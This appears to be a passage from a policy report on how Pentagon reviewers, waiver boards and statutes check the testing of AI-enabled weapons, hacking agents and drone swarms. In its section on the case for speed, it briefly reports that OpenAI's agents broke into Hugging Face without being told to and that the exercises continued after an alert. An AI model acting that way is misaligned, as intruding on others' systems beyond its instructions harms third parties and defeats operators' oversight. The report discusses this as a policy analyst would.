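| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Probably, although the directive reserves waivers for the Deputy Secretary |
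| Range safety limits | Yes, although the commander could still refuse unless a superior gave an order |
| Weapons safety boards, Army safety release and signed risk acceptance | Yes |
| Legal review of a new weapon | The review, but not the law of war |
| Authorization to join a military network | The procedure, but not the statutory duty to protect the network |
| Institutional review board | No; only the agency head can waive the regulation, under its own conditions |
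| White House rule on large experiments | No; it comes from the President |
| Operational test director's approval of a major program's test plan | No; statute |
| Consent of human subjects | No; statute |
| Steps before open-air tests of chemical or biological agents | No; statute |
| FAA control of civil airspace | No; another agency's legal power |

For Test A, the drone swarm, the board could waive almost everything that protects the town, but not the director's approval, which protects the quality of the evidence. A sponsor could in principle fly without a signed risk acceptance but would still need enough drones to produce good data. For Test B, the hacking agent, the board could relax the Pentagon's network rules but could not authorize anyone to enter a stranger's computer. Test C, the persuasion trial, has the best protection because Congress wrote the consent requirement into law.

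The board does not appear to have published any waiver, and the strategy does not require it to publish its decisions or report them to Congress. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it has waived a testing rule, concentrated on contracts and hiring, or done very little. A waiver of the senior review would presumably trigger the notice to Congress that the fiscal 2026 defence act requires, but a waiver of a range safety limit would not.

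A reviewer who finds a gap in a file should ask the sponsor to state in writing whether the board, or anyone else, has waived a requirement. A proper waiver would identify the requirement, the test and the waiver's expiry date. A general statement that the board has cleared the work is not enough, because the board can approve a contract before it has approved any flight under it.

### Deadlines for saying no

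Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September requires signed reasons for a refusal. Requests unanswered for 30 days go to his office. The memo covers fielding and use, so it sets no deadline for a range commander considering a test. It will still affect tests, because approvers depend on test results and the memo changes what they may do with them.

ExecutiveGov reports that when testing points to low or manageable risk, approvers will issue interim or time-limited approvals that let troops use the system while officials finish the longer-term paperwork. A short early test can therefore be enough to put a weapon into use, which gives the sponsor more reason to want that test to go well and less reason to pay for a harder one later. The missing evidence may then come from real use, as it did near El Paso, where the Pentagon and the FAA tested a laser together only after two uses had closed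 civil airspace.

Approvers must also accept paperwork from any other service or federal agency that has already cleared the same equipment, configuration or test result. This saves work when the first review was sound, but it can also spread one approver's mistake to the others. The memo has no matching rule for refusals. Even a well-founded objection goes only to the counter-drone task force, which may or may not pass it on.

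The corrected copy, dated 5 November, tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to Vincent. The correction itself removed references to a deputy general counsel who would have helped with legal reviews, and the services now send completed reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. A fairer record would also include the risks of each approval.

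If the Pentagon extended the 30-day rule to tests, a reviewer could protect a refusal by giving it early, since the memo requires an answer but not approval. The range commander for Test A could reply within a week that the sponsor has not shown how far the drones can fly, and promise to reconsider once it has. Waiting until day 29 is riskier because the Secretary's office may then ask why nobody has decided.

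### Cuts to the operational test director's office

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test director's office to shrink from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which summarizes a GAO audit. In his memo, he projected that this would save $300 million a year. Staffing had risen to 45 positions by September 2025.

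Published figures for the size of the cut differ because they count different things. Civilian positions fell from 126 to 30, a cut of 76%, then partly recovered to 45, which leaves a cut of about 64%. Defense News reported at the time that the office was losing more than half its staff. That lower figure probably counts the people working there, including military officers, rather than authorized positions, some of which were vacant. Schmidt and Guertin (2025) write in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* that Hegseth cut the office's "resources" by 80%, which probably includes the contractors. The number of positions is the most useful figure for judging whether the office can still review test plans, but it understates the lost capacity because it leaves out contractors.

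The office's list of programs under oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. Some programs left the list because they finished testing or because the Pentagon cancelled or merged them. The office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even so, each position now has nearly four programs to cover, compared with about two before the staff cuts. GAO also found gaps in expertise, including in electronic warfare. In Test A, such a gap could leave nobody able to judge whether the jamming was realistic.

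The audit also describes a way around the director's veto, a Pentagon fast track called the middle tier of acquisition that skips many of the usual steps in buying a weapon. Federal law does not count fast-track efforts as major programs, so their test plans need the director's approval only if the director designates them for oversight. The director's office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these efforts, and by February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of about 110. Its staff warned GAO that the services could use the fast track to avoid testing that the law would otherwise require.

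GAO found a risk, but Military Times notes that the audit did not confirm any case in which a weapon reached troops with a fault that the smaller office had missed. Such a case might take years to come to light, so the lack of confirmed cases so far is weak evidence either way.

### The October 2026 audit of responsible AI

A second GAO report, published on 14 October 2026, examined how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division that promotes them had filled 3 of its 10 authorized positions as of February, and that 29 of the 64 efforts the Pentagon had planned in 2022 were unfinished. The working council where the division and the services discuss problems stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed in August 2025. Four parts of the Pentagon said that during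 the gap they had difficulties the council could have eased, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

GAO also surveyed officials on 10 AI projects, including systems that identify targets. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, four said the project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI in all, so the survey cannot show how common these problems are.

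The division never had a veto over tests. The principles come from a memo, which Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, distinguished from a binding instruction. The vacancies matter because other reviewers rely on the division's guidance and expertise. A range commander who needs to know what to ask about a neural network has few people to consult. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and give the council a clear schedule, but had done neither by 22 October.

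### Secrecy, new labels and new sponsors

The January strategy orders the Pentagon to speed up "special initiatives" described in classified annexes. Some of these may involve tests as dangerous as Test A or B, but only people with the right clearances can find out. Secrecy also weakens the operational test director's legal powers, because the definition of a major program excludes any program the Secretary declares highly sensitive and classified. The director has to designate such a program for oversight before the veto applies. A reviewer who receives only a summary of a secret safety analysis should refuse to sign until someone with the necessary clearance and no stake in the program has read the full analysis.

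Relabelling becomes easier as testing and use merge. The strategy calls for "continuous field experimentation", in which operators use new AI and developers update it based on the operators' feedback. It also calls for the latest commercial models to be in service within 30 days of public release. One of its priority projects, Swarm Forge, will have elite units and technology companies "discover, test, and scale" ways of fighting with AI. Such an activity could be labelled a test, an exercise or a deployment, depending on who classifies it.

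Schmidt and Guertin, both former operational test directors, also want front-line units to try out new systems, provided that this happens "in a controlled and reversible way". That condition is a better guide for reviewers than whether the sponsor calls the activity a test or a pilot deployment. If a sponsor flies an armed swarm near a town to find out what it will do, the people there need the same protection in either case. The reviewer can ask what the sponsor hopes to learn, and whether staff can undo the result if the system behaves badly.

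A sponsor can also take a rejected test to a second range, which may approve it without knowing that the first one refused. Sponsors can also replace a contractor that refuses. In May 2026, the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers authorized for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to War on the Rocks, a national security magazine. The magazine also reports that the President, in his June memorandum on AI, told the Pentagon to end contracts with companies that restrict what it can do with their technology.

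The simplest remedy is to require every test application to list earlier refusals and the reasons for them. A second range could still approve the test, but it would have to explain why it disagreed. It would also be much easier to prove that an applicant's list was false than that its risk estimate was bad.

### The case for speed

The Department of War strategy bases its argument for speed on a single claim, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An AI system is aligned if it does what its operators intend, so imperfect alignment could mean anything from a badly worded report to a drone that attacks the wrong target.

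If a counter-drone system would save two soldiers' lives a month, delaying it three months for review means six more deaths. These deaths are easy to overlook because no accident investigation will connect them to the reviewer. Officials may lose their careers if they approve a test that kills someone, but they usually face no consequences for blocking a useful test without good reason. This gives reviewers a personal reason to be too cautious. Requiring them to explain refusals corrects some of that bias.

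Rivals will not wait for an American review either, and an adversary that tests its drones in combat every week learns faster than a military that waits a year for permission. It may use what it learns against soldiers who have an older system or none. War on the Rocks reports that a single network authorization can take 12 to 18 months, while leading AI models change every few months. A model approved at that pace is out of date when it enters service. The same article criticizes much of the strategy but calls the removal of many non-statutory barriers "long overdue".

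Even auditors at GAO think some of the Pentagon's testing rules are too slow. In December 2025 they made 13 recommendations and urged the Pentagon to update its testing policies so that troops could get weapons sooner, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Hegseth said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

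The argument also applies to refusals of tests. Someone who cares about safety should want more tests, because if a range commander blocks Test A, the army may send the swarm into battle with less evidence, and soldiers may discover its faults under fire.

### What the critics answer

Schmidt and Guertin argue that cutting tests can delay the use of a new weapon, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they do not know, and a good test report shows when to trust it. They also warn that an impressive demonstration can hide a fault that only an independent test would reveal. They are defending their old office, and they do not say how many faults it found. They accept that testing has to become faster and more automated, but object that the Pentagon dismissed experienced testers before it had reliable tools to replace them.

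War on the Rocks makes a similar point about the January strategy, arguing that the board "cannot waive its way out of a capacity problem". Waiving paperwork does not give a project the engineers, computers or test data it lacks. According to the magazine, the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects and had not explained their status. Approval rules were evidently not the only cause of delay.

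Another objection, a legal one, is that a rule is negotiable, and no longer a minimum standard, if a board can waive it at any monthly meeting. The sponsor will prepare a strong case for the waiver, but the board may have nobody whose job is to argue against it. The problem gets worse as experienced contracting and testing staff leave, because good waiver decisions depend on the judgement of the people making them.

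The argument for speed is also weaker for people near a test than for soldiers, who benefit from haste. Fitting smaller batteries might delay the first flight by a few weeks, a short delay even for a sponsor in a hurry. In Test B, checking that the range has no open connection might take days. The strategy's sentence about imperfect alignment dates from January, six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, and anyone who repeats it now should take that attack into account.

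### Evidence that could settle the argument

Both sides are making a claim about numbers that nobody has published. A review saves more lives than it costs if:

chance that it finds a serious fault × lives the fault would cost > months of delay × lives lost per month

In the counter-drone example, a three-month review delays a system that would have saved six lives in that time. If a serious fault would kill 20 people, the review is worth the delay only if it has more than a 30% chance of finding one. If the chance is 10%, the review saves two lives on average but the delay loses six, and Hegseth is right. If the chance is still 10% but the system would save only one life every five months, the delay loses 0.6 lives, and his critics are right. The answer can therefore differ between weapons, which is a reason to distrust any general rule favoring speed or caution.

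The Pentagon could use its own files to count how often independent tests have found serious faults that the developers' tests missed. It could also record how much of each delay came from waiting for a reviewer, and how much from late funding, broken prototypes or missing parts. If reviewers cause only two weeks of a year's delay, waiving the review will not shorten it much.

War on the Rocks reports that in 2024 the Pentagon's Maven system correctly identified objects 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts in the same evaluations. No newer public figure shows whether the gap has closed. If it has, that would support the case for fielding the system early and improving it in use.

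After a few years, an auditor could compare the 15 fast-track efforts on the director's list with the roughly 95 that are not, looking at how soon each group reached troops and how many serious faults appeared afterwards. The comparison would be weak, because the director presumably chose the 15 for a reason, and 15 is a small sample. If a fifth of all fast-track weapons had a serious fault and oversight made no difference, there would still be about a 17% chance that at most one of the 15 had a fault, which would make the oversight look effective. Choosing some efforts for oversight at random would remove the selection bias, and doing so for several years would enlarge the sample.

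### What makes a veto hold

**A basis in statute** stops a minister from waiving the veto, but somebody must still be able to notice a violation and act on it. Congress's ban on firing an anti-satellite missile at objects in orbit held, partly because everybody could see whether the Air Force had done it. Violations are harder to see under the federal law that requires the Pentagon to analyse the impact before it reduces its planned civilian workforce. The Pentagon shed about 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, and GAO found that it had not assessed the effects, according to Noury (2026), in *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. In March the White House budget director told agencies that GAO's views were "not binding".

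A separate budget should keep a sponsor from underfunding its reviewer, but money is not enough. There was $10.6 million for overseeing fast-track weapons, but Hegseth later removed most of the positions of the people who would have done the work. Congress would also have to set a minimum number of staff.

**Access to secret data** lets the reviewer check the sponsor's claims. In the Hawaiian bunker case, the court could not establish whether the Navy planned to store nuclear weapons, so it could not enforce the duty to study the danger. Kennedy's science adviser, by contrast, could order his own study.

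**Protected tenure** matters because reviewers who refuse an important test may annoy the people who control their careers. At least 20 generals, admirals and civilian leaders have been fired or have left since Hegseth took office, several without a public explanation, according to CBS News' *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out*. None of the published reasons concerns a refused test, but a range commander might still take the departures as a warning. The director of the Commerce Department's AI center lasted only days. The Constitution limits how far Congress can protect officials from dismissal. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress could not protect the single head of a consumer finance agency from being fired by the President. Congress has more freedom to protect junior staff, or to require written reasons for moving a range commander.

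When refusal is the default, a test cannot start until someone approves it. Kennedy's rule worked this way. OpenAI's hacking exercises did not, and they continued after the alert of 27 June because the staff on call saw no need to stop them. The counter-drone memo falls in between, because if no one responds, the next step is a call to the Secretary's office rather than approval.

**Requiring a written override reported to the legislature** does not stop a determined President. The research satellite was still destroyed after Reagan signed his certificate, but the certificate made him publicly responsible for the decision, and Congress soon banned further tests.

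| Veto | In statute | Own budget | Secret data | Protected tenure | Silence means no | Overrides reported to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test director | Yes | Partly | Yes | Weak | Yes | No override allowed |
| Health review of open-air chemical tests | Yes | No | Yes | No | Only if the health secretary orders a review | Yes |
| Institutional review board | Consent rule only | No | Sees the study plan | No | Yes | No override allowed |
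| Senior review of autonomous weapons | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Range commander | No | No | Depends on the program | No | Yes | No |

The town in Test A depends mainly on the range commander, who has the fewest of these protections. Congress could strengthen the commander's position without creating a new office. It could write a limit on public risk into law and require anyone who overrules the commander to send signed reasons to the armed services committees before the drones fly.
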